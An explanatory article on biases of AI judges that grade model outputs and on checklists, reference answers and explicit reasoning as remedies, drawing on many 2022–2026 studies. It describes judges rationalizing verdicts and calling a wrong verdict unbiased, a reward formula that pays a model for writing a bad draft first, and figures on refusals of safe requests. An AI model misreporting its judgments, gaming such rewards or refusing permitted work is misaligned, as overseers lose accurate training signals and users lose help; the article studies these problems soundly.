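# Checklists, reference answers and explicit reasoning as remedies for bias in AI judges

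## AI judges, written principles and the biases of a single verdict

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of AI models. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge receives an instruction, a user's question and one or more answers, and returns a verdict. The instruction often includes principles from a constitution, a written document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. But judges are biased, and their verdicts shift with the length of an answer, its place in the prompt or the name of its supposed author. Researchers have tried checklists, reference answers and explicit reasoning as remedies.

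### One question, three ways to grade

Suppose a user with a sore throat asks whether to take antibiotics left over from last year. One model says no in two sentences, explaining that viruses cause most sore throats and antibiotics do nothing against them. It also advises seeing a doctor if the sore throat lasts more than a week. Another model writes four friendly paragraphs about rest, honey and warm drinks, and ends by saying the leftover pills are worth a try.

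Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, drew up a constitution of 75 principles from public input. Three of the principles are that the judge should prefer the answer that is most honest and reliable, the one that is "least dangerous or hateful", and the one with "the most good qualities".

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads both answers and picks the better one, which here ought to be the short one. In direct assessment, it reads one answer and gives a number, say 8 out of 10. In checklist grading, somebody first turns the principles into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer explains that antibiotics do not work against viruses and whether it advises against taking the old pills. The judge answers each question, and a fixed rule produces the score, for example by taking the share of yeses.

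A checklist is one kind of rubric, or written grading guide. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide a judgment. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic one scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic one turns every criterion into a yes-or-no question. Pairwise comparison and direct assessment usually end in a holistic verdict, a single preference or score with no breakdown for a reader to inspect.

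### Where the grades go

Many of these grades become training labels. In the original method, described in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the reinforcement learning phase uses AI feedback based on the principles, instead of human feedback, to choose the more harmless output. In the sore-throat case, the label would mark the short answer as better, and training would make such answers more likely. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude still uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

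A grade can also be used directly as a reward. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, broke Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A judge scored candidate answers on each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of those scores. The team then fine-tuned models on the highest-scoring candidate for every prompt.

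Anthropic also uses its constitution to evaluate models. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), it generated about 1,000 test conversations, roughly 25 for each of 40 areas of the constitution. A version of Claude Opus 4.6, with the relevant constitutional text in its prompt, scored every conversation on 15 dimensions, from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment. The company acknowledges that the scores may inherit that model's biases, though it does not think this drove the results. It also calls these graders, used here for evaluation, "concrete enough to serve as a direct training signal".

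### Five biases

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Experimenters test for it by swapping the two answers and checking whether the judge still picks the same answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran this test on seven judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. For the two judges from 2024, the swap changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 beyond what chance explains. For the five judges from 2026, it changed at most 6. Position bias, the best-known bias of AI judges, has therefore mostly faded, at least in strong general-purpose models.

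Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers that are no better. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paired 50 answers with expansions almost three times as long that added no new facts. Each judge's score was the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 favored shorter answers at −0.12. Newer judges seem to favor shorter answers more strongly. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five of their 2026 judges showed a bias against the padded one. Some of that may be fair, since padding can make an answer less clear, but nobody should assume whether a judge will favor longer or shorter answers.

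Self-preference bias is a judge's undue favour towards its own outputs or those of its model family. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of one form of this bias. The model graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, and was sometimes told that Claude had produced them and sometimes that another company's model had. It scored the same transcript about 0.1 points higher out of 10 under the Claude label. The effect is small, but the test measures only the influence of the label. It cannot detect whether a judge favours the style of its own family when there is no label.

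Authority bias is undue trust in citations, titles and institutions. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took factual questions with one correct and one incorrect answer and added invented studies and scholarly jargon to the incorrect one. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the correct answer in 78.8% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 71.2% and Gemma 4 in 51.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of these errors were ordinary mistakes. But adding a warning about authority cues to the prompt raised Gemma 4 to 74.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.6%, so the citations probably caused many of the errors.

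Majority-opinion bias, or the bandwagon effect, is a tendency to favour whatever most people are said to believe. Lukassen and colleagues tested for it by appending sentences such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question", always in support of the worse answer. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, and none of the 2026 judges clearly exceeded the team's threshold for bias of 5 in 100. The effect reappeared in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Two such models built on Qwen3.8-27B changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100.

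These five get most of the attention, but other biases are sometimes larger. Soumik also compared the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and four of five judges favoured markdown by 0.40 to 0.76 on the same scale as above. Two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on a small sample of 30 pairs, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

### Bias and random error

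A judge can also be wrong by accident. Ask it the same question twice and it may give two different scores. The distinction matters because repetition cures only one of the two problems. Write a score as

score = quality + bias + noise

where the noise differs from one grading to the next and averages to zero. Over *n* independent gradings, the typical size of the noise shrinks by a factor of √*n*. The bias stays exactly where it was.

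Suppose a long answer deserves a 6 and a short one a 6.5, but the judge adds one point to the long answer for its length. Suppose also that the noise in each grading follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If each answer is graded once, the long answer wins about 59% of the time. If 25 gradings of each are averaged, it wrongly wins about 88% of the time, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias toward length.

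Averaging repeated verdicts can reduce some biases, if the evaluator can vary the feature that causes them. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a 2026 paper on training models with the preferences of representative panels, had GPT-5.2 rank answers against a 75-clause constitution built from public input. The judge ranked the answers to each question five times, in a new random order each time. Repetition reduces random error, and shuffling turns a preference for answers listed early into random error, so repetition reduces that too. The same method can't reduce a bias based on length, because an answer's length stays the same in every ranking.

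Averaging the verdicts of several judges reduces bias only to the extent that the judges' biases differ. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about evaluations whose graders come largely from one model family, since their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Accuracy and consistency

Experiments on AI judges use two basic measurements. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a known label, such as which answer is factually correct. Consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the experimenter changes only an irrelevant feature, called a cue. Yin and colleagues use accuracy for most biases and consistency for position bias.

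Raw consistency mixes bias with noise, because some verdicts would have changed anyway. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same everyday prompts twice, GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 98.2% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 5.5 only 90.7%. They therefore subtract:

excess = (share of verdicts unchanged on plain repetition) − (share unchanged after the cue)

If 12 in 100 of Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts change when a cue is added, the cue accounts for fewer than 3 of those changes, since about 9 would have happened without it.

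Neither measurement is enough alone. Suppose two judges compare ten pairs of answers, and the shorter answer is better in seven of them. One judge always picks the longer answer, while the other is careful but makes random errors.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Same verdict after the answers swap places | Same verdict after padding makes the shorter answer the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
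| Careful but noisy | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The length-driven judge scores perfectly on the swap test but is wrong in most cases. Each consistency test checks only a particular feature, so a judge can pass every test it is given and still have a bias that none of them checked for.

Accuracy can mislead too. After the padding, the length-driven judge is right in 7 cases out of 10, though its judgment is no better. Something similar happened with real data in experiments by Lukassen and colleagues, where the typical typed decision model tended to reject answers with fake citations. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The team also found that the benchmark they were building on always showed the better answer first, which would have made a judge that favored the first answer look accurate, so they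 shuffled the order.

### Why a single verdict is exposed

In the sore throat example, the judge might rate the short answer 9 for honesty, 9 for safety and 5 for "good qualities", and the long one 5, 4 and 9. The short answer wins 7.7 to 6.0 if the three ratings have equal weight, but the long one wins 7.2 to 6.6 if the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A holistic verdict shows neither the ratings nor the weights, and the judge may weight them differently from one question to the next. A principle as loose as "the most good qualities" also lets the judge count length or a warm tone as a quality.

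Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, because it does not settle which principle wins when two conflict. They compared two ways of applying the same principles. In one, a judge read all the principles and chose between two answers. In the other, a model voted on each principle separately and the majority decided. The two procedures agreed on only 73% of pairs, where coin flips would agree on 50%. Part of the ambiguity is in the individual principles. Two different models voting on the same principle agreed 73% of the time, while the same model voting twice agreed with itself 81% of the time.

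The judge's unstated weighting is not necessarily worse than a majority vote. It matched the human choices in the data slightly more often, 64.5% against 60.7%. Giving every principle an equal vote is crude, because some principles matter more than others. But an outsider cannot tell a sensible weighting from a preference for long answers, because the judge outputs only a single letter or number either way. Gaebler and colleagues similarly complain that using preference judgments as a source of rewards hides what the reward favours.

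Each of the three remedies addresses a different part of this problem. With a checklist, the judge answers one narrow question per criterion and a fixed rule combines the results, so the judge no longer decides how much each criterion counts. A reference answer is an example of a good answer, which the judge sees alongside the one it grades so that it can compare their content. With explicit reasoning, the judge writes out an analysis before its verdict, either because it is prompted to or because its developer trained it to.

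Explicit reasoning works as a remedy only if the written reasons produce the verdict. There is reason to suspect that judges sometimes rationalize instead, justifying a verdict they reached on other grounds. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work by Wu and Aji in which judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and defended the choice by praising surface form. Yin and colleagues asked judges to review their own verdicts for authority bias, and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 28 of its 106 wrong verdicts. When the review failed, the judge typically recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased.

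## Replacing one verdict with a check for each principle

A checklist takes the choice and the weighting of criteria away from the judge. Whether this removes bias depends mostly on the questions.

### From a principle to a score

The first step is to turn each principle into yes-or-no questions. A developer can use one fixed set for all prompts or a new set for each prompt. A fixed set is easier to audit, but a new set can name the facts that a good answer to that prompt needs. With thousands of prompts, a language model usually has to write the new sets.

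The second step is to decide which questions apply, since a constitution covers far more than any one conversation. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of a rule on animal protection and a conversation about cybercrime. The judge, Llama 3 70B, could not rate such pairs reliably when "yes" and "no" were the only options, so the researchers added a third, "irrelevant". They then scored each rule by subtracting the probability the judge gave to "no" from the probability it gave to "yes". When a rule is irrelevant, both probabilities shrink and the score is near zero.

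In the third step, the judge answers the questions, either in separate calls or all in one. A single call takes less compute because the judge processes the conversation only once, but it makes it easier for one answer to influence the next (the halo effect).

The fourth step combines the verdicts:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

A verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and criteria that do not apply are left out of both sums. A negative criterion describes a fault, such as recommending a dangerous drug, and has a negative weight, so it subtracts points when the fault is present. Because the denominator leaves out negative weights, a perfect answer scores 1, and a bad enough answer scores below 0. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this ratio of points awarded to points possible for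 HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from physicians. They then clip the benchmark average to between 0 and 100% so that rare negative scores do not distort the reported figure.

Shen and colleagues also point out that a developer can rewrite any negative criterion as a positive one. "Recommends the leftover pills" at −5 becomes "does not recommend the leftover pills" at +5. The ranking of answers to one question stays the same, because every answer gains 5 points. But an empty answer, which used to score 0, now earns 5 points for not recommending the pills. That can matter when a developer averages scores over many questions.

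### A long answer against a short one

In the sore-throat example, the long answer won the holistic comparison by 7.2 to 6.6 when the judge gave "good qualities" 60% of the weight. Here are the same two answers on a checklist of five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against taking the leftover antibiotics | 5 | yes | no |
| Explains that antibiotics do not work against viruses | 3 | yes | no |
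| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | yes | no |
| Suggests a way to ease the symptoms | 2 | no | yes |
| Suggests trying the leftover pills | −5 | no | yes |

The positive weights add up to 13. The short answer scores (5 + 3 + 3) / 13 = 0.85, and the long one scores (2 − 5) / 13 = −0.23. The long answer still gets two points for the honey and warm drinks, which seems fair. It gets nothing for its friendly tone or its four paragraphs, because no question covers them.

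If somebody adds "Is the answer thorough?" with a weight of 3, the bad long answer still loses. But the new criterion can favor a version of the short answer padded to three times its length without a single added fact. The two versions tie at 0.85 on the original five criteria. With the new one, a judge that mistakes length for thoroughness gives the padded version 14/16 = 0.88 and the original 11/16 = 0.69. This kind of comparison is common in training, where the candidates often come from the same model and are about equally correct.

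The remedy is to say what a thorough answer would contain, for example "names two symptoms that need a doctor's attention". Longer answers still have some advantage. If every criterion checks for the presence of something and none has a negative weight, extra text can turn a no into a yes but hardly ever the reverse, so a model can raise its score by mentioning everything that might be on the list. A criterion with a negative weight for repetition or irrelevant material penalizes this padding.

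### An early test against position and length bias

*Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested judging answers one criterion at a time before yes-or-no checklists became common. The method splits a pairwise comparison into three stages. In the branch stage, the judge reads only the user's question and lists criteria for judging the answers, such as relevance and clarity. In the solve stage, it scores both answers on each criterion separately, for instance from 1 to 5. In the merge stage, the program adds up the scores, or the judge reads the separate evaluations and picks a winner. The program then repeats the process with the answers in the opposite order and declares a tie if the winner changes.

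The researchers used writing questions from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations with human preferences. They measured position bias as the share of verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the answers. They measured length bias as the share of cases in which humans preferred the shorter answer and the judge did not.

| Judge and method | Agreement with humans | Position bias | Length bias |
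|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, picks a winner directly | 43% | 51.7% | 54.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, gives each answer one score | 45% | 30.0% | 48.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, lists criteria but grades them all in one call | 43% | 43.0% | 54.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, majority of repeated verdicts | 52% | 35.7% | 48.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, Branch-Solve-Merge | 55% | 17.3% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4, direct verdict | 59% | 17.3% | 39.1% |
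| GPT-4, Branch-Solve-Merge | 62% | 17.0% | 36.8% |

When LLaMA-2-70B wrote criteria and then graded answers on all of them in one call, its length bias barely changed and its agreement with humans did not improve. Grading each criterion separately reduced the bias and improved agreement, and it also beat majority voting with the same number of calls. Some of the fall in position bias came from asking for two scores instead of a winner, which had already cut it from 51.7% to 30.0%.

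GPT-4 gained much less, and its position bias did not change. Lukassen and colleagues found that strong judges now show little position bias even without decomposition, so this benefit probably matters mainly for weak judges.

The length result is harder to interpret. A judge that makes fewer mistakes of every kind will also make fewer when the shorter answer is better, so part of the improvement may come from better overall accuracy. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate a preference for length, and that humans often prefer longer answers too. They attribute the drop to length being at most one criterion, with the others measuring something else. This explanation holds only if the other criteria do not reward length indirectly.

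### Writing criteria that tell answers apart

Poorly chosen criteria can make a judge less accurate than having no criteria at all. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a checklist, but only 42.9% of the time, below chance, with a checklist it had written from the question alone. The researchers attribute the drop to generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. Ties may also have contributed, because an answer wins only if it scores strictly higher, and two competent answers will often satisfy the same generic criteria.

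Their own method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, builds a checklist in a loop:

1. GPT-4o reads the question and eight sample answers, four of its own and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight answers satisfy a criterion, GPT-4o splits it into narrower ones. "Gives safe advice" might become "advises against the leftover pills" and "says when to see a doctor".
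3. One filter removes any criterion that favors answers from Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over answers from GPT-4o. Another removes any criterion that largely repeats an existing one.
4. The loop stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench the average checklist grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The last part of the method sets the weights, and the reasoning behind it explains why overlap between criteria does harm. Shen and colleagues assume that each criterion leans at least slightly towards the better answer. They call the size of that lean its edge, μ. The rest of a criterion's verdict is error, and a matrix Σ records how the errors of different criteria vary together. For weights *w*, they show that

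probability of a wrong verdict ≤ exp(−R/2), where R = (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

A large R therefore guarantees a low error rate. If *n* equally good criteria have equal weights, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then R is the same as for *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent criteria. Twenty criteria give the same R as about seven independent ones when the correlation is 0.1, and fewer than two when it is 0.5. Errors can correlate because the criteria share a bias towards long answers, for example, and adding more criteria with the same bias hardly helps.

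The method gives less weight to criteria whose scores are correlated. It sets the weights to Σ^(−1/2) times a vector of ones, a procedure called whitening. This needs no human labels because it estimates the correlations from unlabeled scores. If two criteria correlate at 0.8 and a third is independent of both, the first two get a weight of 0.75 each and the third gets 1. The sore-throat checklist counts nearly the same decision twice because two of its criteria, advising against the pills and suggesting them, are near opposites.

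With the full method, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 73.3%. Equal weights gave 70.0%, so most of the gain came from the criteria rather than the weighting. On a set of 10,200 human preferences, its accuracy rose from 67.1% to 73.7%. Llama 3.1 405B gained less, rising from 57.4% to 64.8% on JudgeBench and from 66.9% to 70.9% on the human preferences.

But much of the improvement on JudgeBench depended on Gemini's sample answers. GPT-4o reached just 62.3% accuracy when it had only its own samples. JudgeBench questions often have a correct solution, and criteria based on a stronger model's answers can include that solution in the checklist. To that extent, the method resembles giving the judge a reference answer.

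The experiment also did not measure bias directly, and its first filter could let a length bias through. The filter keeps criteria on which GPT-4o beats Llama 3 8B, so if GPT-4o also writes longer answers, a criterion such as "is thorough" passes easily.

Checklists can also make a result depend less on the choice of judge. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 to grade 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. With holistic scores from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 models. With yes-or-no criteria, they agreed on 14, even though each judge answered all the criteria for a response in one call.

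The researchers then removed about a third of the criteria, including those that every model passed or every model failed, and those on which the worst model beat the two best. After that, all three judges agreed on all 16 ranks. The earlier figure of 14 is fairer, because the filters used verdicts from the same judges on the same models. Agreement also doesn't show that the rankings are accurate, because all three judges used criteria written by GPT-5.2, and any bias in those criteria would have affected them all alike.

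### From a constitution to a reward

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, already applied principles one at a time. They wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. For each pair of answers, a model judged which was better under one principle drawn at random. Even a single principle could cover several qualities, since one refers to what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say.

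The team then pooled about 183,000 of these labels, covering all 16 principles, with 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained one preference model on the combined data. That model gives an answer a single number, so readers cannot tell which principle the answer broke. Drawing the principles at random gave each one the same weight on average, but many of them dealt with harm in general, so general harm got more weight than any specific kind. Bai and colleagues did find that varying the principles made the preference model more robust than using one principle for every label.

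OpenAI moved the separate checks into the reward itself. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wrote short statements that are true or false of an answer, which they call propositions. One is that the answer contains a statement of inability to comply, and another is that it criticizes the user's request in judgmental language. Rules then say which combinations of propositions make a better or worse answer for a given kind of request. A grader model answers yes or no for each proposition. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, the method takes a weighted sum of the results and adds it to the score of an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness:

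total reward = helpfulness reward + sum of (weight × proposition)

This gives developers direct control over how a model refuses. It does nothing about biases in the helpfulness reward, which stay in the total.

### QA-LIGN

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) went further and replaced the whole reward with questions from a constitution, whose three principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini expanded these into 40 dimensions and 167 questions, which the researchers edited lightly and then kept fixed. Of the questions, 42 are yes-or-no "gates" and the other 125 are answered with a grade from A to F, so QA-LIGN is a rubric that includes a checklist.

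One harmlessness dimension is avoiding physical harm. Its gate question is whether the answer avoids giving specific steps or tools to cause harm. Its graded questions include how well the answer guides the person to safer options. The judge can mark any question as not applicable.

The scores combine as follows. If a gate fails, its dimension scores −1. Otherwise the dimension gets its lowest grade, where A counts as 1, B as 0.5, C as 0.1, D as −0.5 and F as −1. An A, a B and a C therefore give 0.1, and one excellent grade cannot hide a poor one. The average over a principle's dimensions is the score for that principle. The reward for an answer is

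reward = min(harmlessness, average of the three principles)

so an answer can never score higher than its harmlessness.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with its safety training removed. An identical copy served as the judge, because safety-trained models often refuse to assess harmful text. OpenAI's team had also chosen a grader without safety training. The team first used 500 examples to train the model to write a draft, a short reflection on its faults and a revision. It then ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 harmful requests. At each step, the model wrote five responses to a request, the judge scored the draft and the revision in each, and training favored the responses that scored above the average of the five.

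The reward also includes a bonus equal to ten times the improvement from draft to revision. A draft that scores −1 and a revision that scores 1 earn −1 + 1 + 20 = 20 points, while a perfect draft followed by a perfect revision earns 2. The formula therefore rewards the model for writing a bad draft first, although Dineen and colleagues expected drafts to improve with longer training. On 50 harmful prompts, two raters found harmful content in 98% of drafts and at most 2% of revisions.

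For comparison, the team trained the same model in the same way with two conventional reward models, Skywork-Reward and URM, which each output a single score. They also trained a version with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe final answer.

| Training method, 100 steps | Attack success, six standard test sets | Attack success, HarmBench | Safe requests refused |
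|---|---|---|---|
| QA-LIGN | 26.3% | 50.9% | 0.67% |
| Skywork-Reward | 41.9% | 54.5% | 1.00% |
| URM | 42.8% | 55.1% | 0.67% |
| DPO | 61.4% | 66.6% | 4.8% |

On the standard test sets, QA-LIGN cut successful attacks by about 37% compared with the better of the two single-score rewards. On HarmBench, which uses seven methods of attack, its lead is small and a little doubtful, because the published results for QA-LIGN and Skywork-Reward are identical on two of the seven, including the margins of error. A copying error seems likely, since the preprint by Dineen and colleagues lists 57.2% for QA-LIGN on one of these two methods and the published paper lists 54.5%.

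The low refusal rates came from the draft-and-revise format, which all three reinforcement learning runs shared. When the team used QA-LIGN's questions without that format, the model refused 23% of safe requests.

For the same number of training steps, QA-LIGN used 40 GPU-hours and a single-score reward used 5. DPO with eight times as many steps took 2 GPU-hours and did better on HarmBench, at 42.3%, though it refused 6.5% of safe requests.

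The comparison also leaves open how much of the gain came from decomposition, although it shows that a reward made of separate checks can work well in practice. Skywork-Reward and URM give one score, but they also differ from QA-LIGN's judge in their training and in what they reward. A cleaner test would have the same Llama judge read the same three principles and give one overall score, which none of the baselines did.

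It also tested safety rather than length bias. The helpfulness dimensions include "completeness" and "depth", either of which can reintroduce length bias. A question about "simple and concise language" favors shorter answers.

### When principles conflict

A flat sum puts a price on every principle, so an answer with enough points for helpfulness can pay for a violation. QA-LIGN's cap is meant to prevent that. Dineen and colleagues give the example of a novelist who asks how a helpful AI would reply to a character who wants to hack his wife's email. Suppose the judge scores three replies like this:

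| Reply | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Flat average | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions for stealing the password | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.33 | −0.80 |
| Bare refusal | −0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A scene in which the AI declines and the story goes on | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The instructions score slightly higher than the refusal under the flat average, but lowest under the cap. The cap does not push the model towards refusing everything, because the scene scores highest under both rules.

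But the cap is only as strict as the harmlessness score, which is itself an average over up to 14 dimensions. Suppose the instructions fail two dimensions, safety and legality, and get top marks on the other 12, which concern things like child safety and stereotypes. Harmlessness is then (12 − 2) / 14 = 0.71. The reward is also 0.71, so the instructions now easily beat the refusal. If the judge instead marks ten of those 12 dimensions as not applicable, and the program leaves them out, harmlessness is (2 − 2) / 4 = 0 and the refusal wins again. In this example, the judge's decision about which dimensions apply determines whether the model learns to help with the hacking.

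A stricter rule would take the lowest score among the harmlessness dimensions instead of the average, so that one failed gate is enough to reject the answer. But judges make mistakes. QA-LIGN has 16 harmlessness gates. If the judge wrongly fails each of them 2% of the time, and its errors are independent, the strict rule rejects about 28% of harmless answers. It might be reasonable to reserve the strict rule for a few serious violations that the judge detects reliably, and to average the rest.

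Some criteria also depend on others. "Explains how to take the medicine" should count only if the user should take it, but simply adding up the scores would give the long sore-throat answer credit for careful dosing instructions. QA-LIGN nests its questions so that completeness counts only if the answer is relevant, and sourcing counts only if the answer is accurate. To save time, the judge answers all the questions together, and the program then discards any grades that depend on a failed question. The same structure would reduce the bias from a criterion like "is thorough", because a wrong answer would get no credit for its length, though two correct answers could still score differently because of length alone.

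## Whether judges score the criteria separately

A judge can answer all the separate questions on a checklist from one general impression. For example, the friendly tone of the long sore-throat answer may lead it to accept a passing mention of viruses as an explanation of why antibiotics do not help. This is the halo effect, which can also start from the score on a single criterion. Chen and colleagues describe the criteria of a rubric as "mutually independent units". Careful wording can make the criteria independent, but the judge also has to score each one separately.

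### What correlated errors cost

As Shen and colleagues showed, correlated errors make a checklist worth fewer independent criteria than it contains. The same discount applies when the score is a plain average of *K* verdicts. Suppose each verdict contains a random error with variance *s*² (the square of its standard deviation), and the errors on any two criteria have correlation *r*. The variance of the total is the sum of *K* variances of *s*² and *K*(*K* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *K*² gives

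variance of the average = (s²/K) × (1 + (K − 1)r)

With ten criteria and independent errors, this variance is 0.10*s*². With a correlation of 0.264, the average in an audit of essay grading described below, it is 0.34*s*², so the ten criteria reduce the variance only about as much as three independent ones would. At that correlation, adding more criteria cannot bring the variance below 0.264*s*².

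Adding criteria to a checklist does not reduce a bias that all the criteria share. If length raises the chance of a yes by 10 percentage points on every criterion, a long answer's share of yeses will be 10 percentage points too high on average, whether the checklist has ten criteria or a hundred.

### Halo in essay grading

Examiners have long graded essays on separate criteria, and researchers have statistical tools for detecting halo in their scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied these tools to 12 AI judges, registering the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge read every essay three times and each time gave, in a single reply, five scores from 0 to 200, one for each official competency.

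The raw correlations between the five scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but they are a poor measure of halo because good writers tend to do well on everything. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty, and then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. A judge shows halo if, when it scores an essay higher than predicted on one competency, it tends to do the same on the other four.

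This residual correlation averaged 0.264. It was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.15, and highest for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, at 0.49. By the formula above, five scores are equivalent to about 3.1 independent ones at a correlation of 0.15 and about 1.7 at 0.49.

Sunkavalli had the AI judges score the same English-language student essays on the same traits as trained human raters, and the judges had lower residual correlations than the humans. The human raters' correlations were at most 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on the other. These had first looked better than the judges' results in the Brazilian test, but that test used different essays, a different language and different criteria.

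| Essays | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human. Sunkavalli trusts this comparison more than the first, but considers the question unresolved. The human figures rose from at most 0.26 to at least 0.36 only because the statistical model now included the AI judges. One likely reason is that the judges far outnumbered the two humans. The model estimates an essay's quality from all the scores together, so it can count an impression the judges share as quality, and a human's disagreement with them as error. For the same reason, 0.264 could be too low, since the model would miss any halo that all 12 judges share.

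The audit also found a large bias that affects all the criteria at once. Llama 3.3-70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human reference on the 1,000-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. The 219-point gap is about 44 points per competency, more than one 40-point step on the scale. Splitting the grade into five competencies did not average this out. Constant severity cancels when the same judge compares two answers, unlike a bias towards long answers, which raises the longer answer's score more. Constant severity still matters if there is a pass mark or if a developer changes judges.

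Some AI judges score criteria separately. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared how closely scores on four criteria for summaries moved together. Two AI judges separated the criteria about as sharply as experts did, and far more sharply than crowd workers. However, they grouped the criteria differently from the experts, and giving different scores for different criteria does not guarantee that the scores are correct.

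### How much of the overall verdict the criteria explain

Some evaluators ask the judge for an overall verdict as well as a score on each criterion, instead of calculating the total with a fixed formula. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how closely such a verdict follows the judge's criterion scores, which they call schematic adherence.

Their test used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. For each question, the judge compared a model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. It rated which answer was better on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall, each time on a five-step scale and all in one reply. The researchers then fitted a regression:

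overall verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + … + β₅ × style + error

The regression finds the weights β that best predict the overall verdicts. A second version adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores, in case the judge combines the criteria nonlinearly. R² is the share of the variance in the overall verdicts that a regression explains, and schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

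| Judge | R², weighted sum only | R², with squares and products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 0.37 to 0.38 | 0.39 to 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.13 |

Feuer and colleagues also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. They conclude that many judges do not apply the rubric as instructed and barely distinguish between its criteria.

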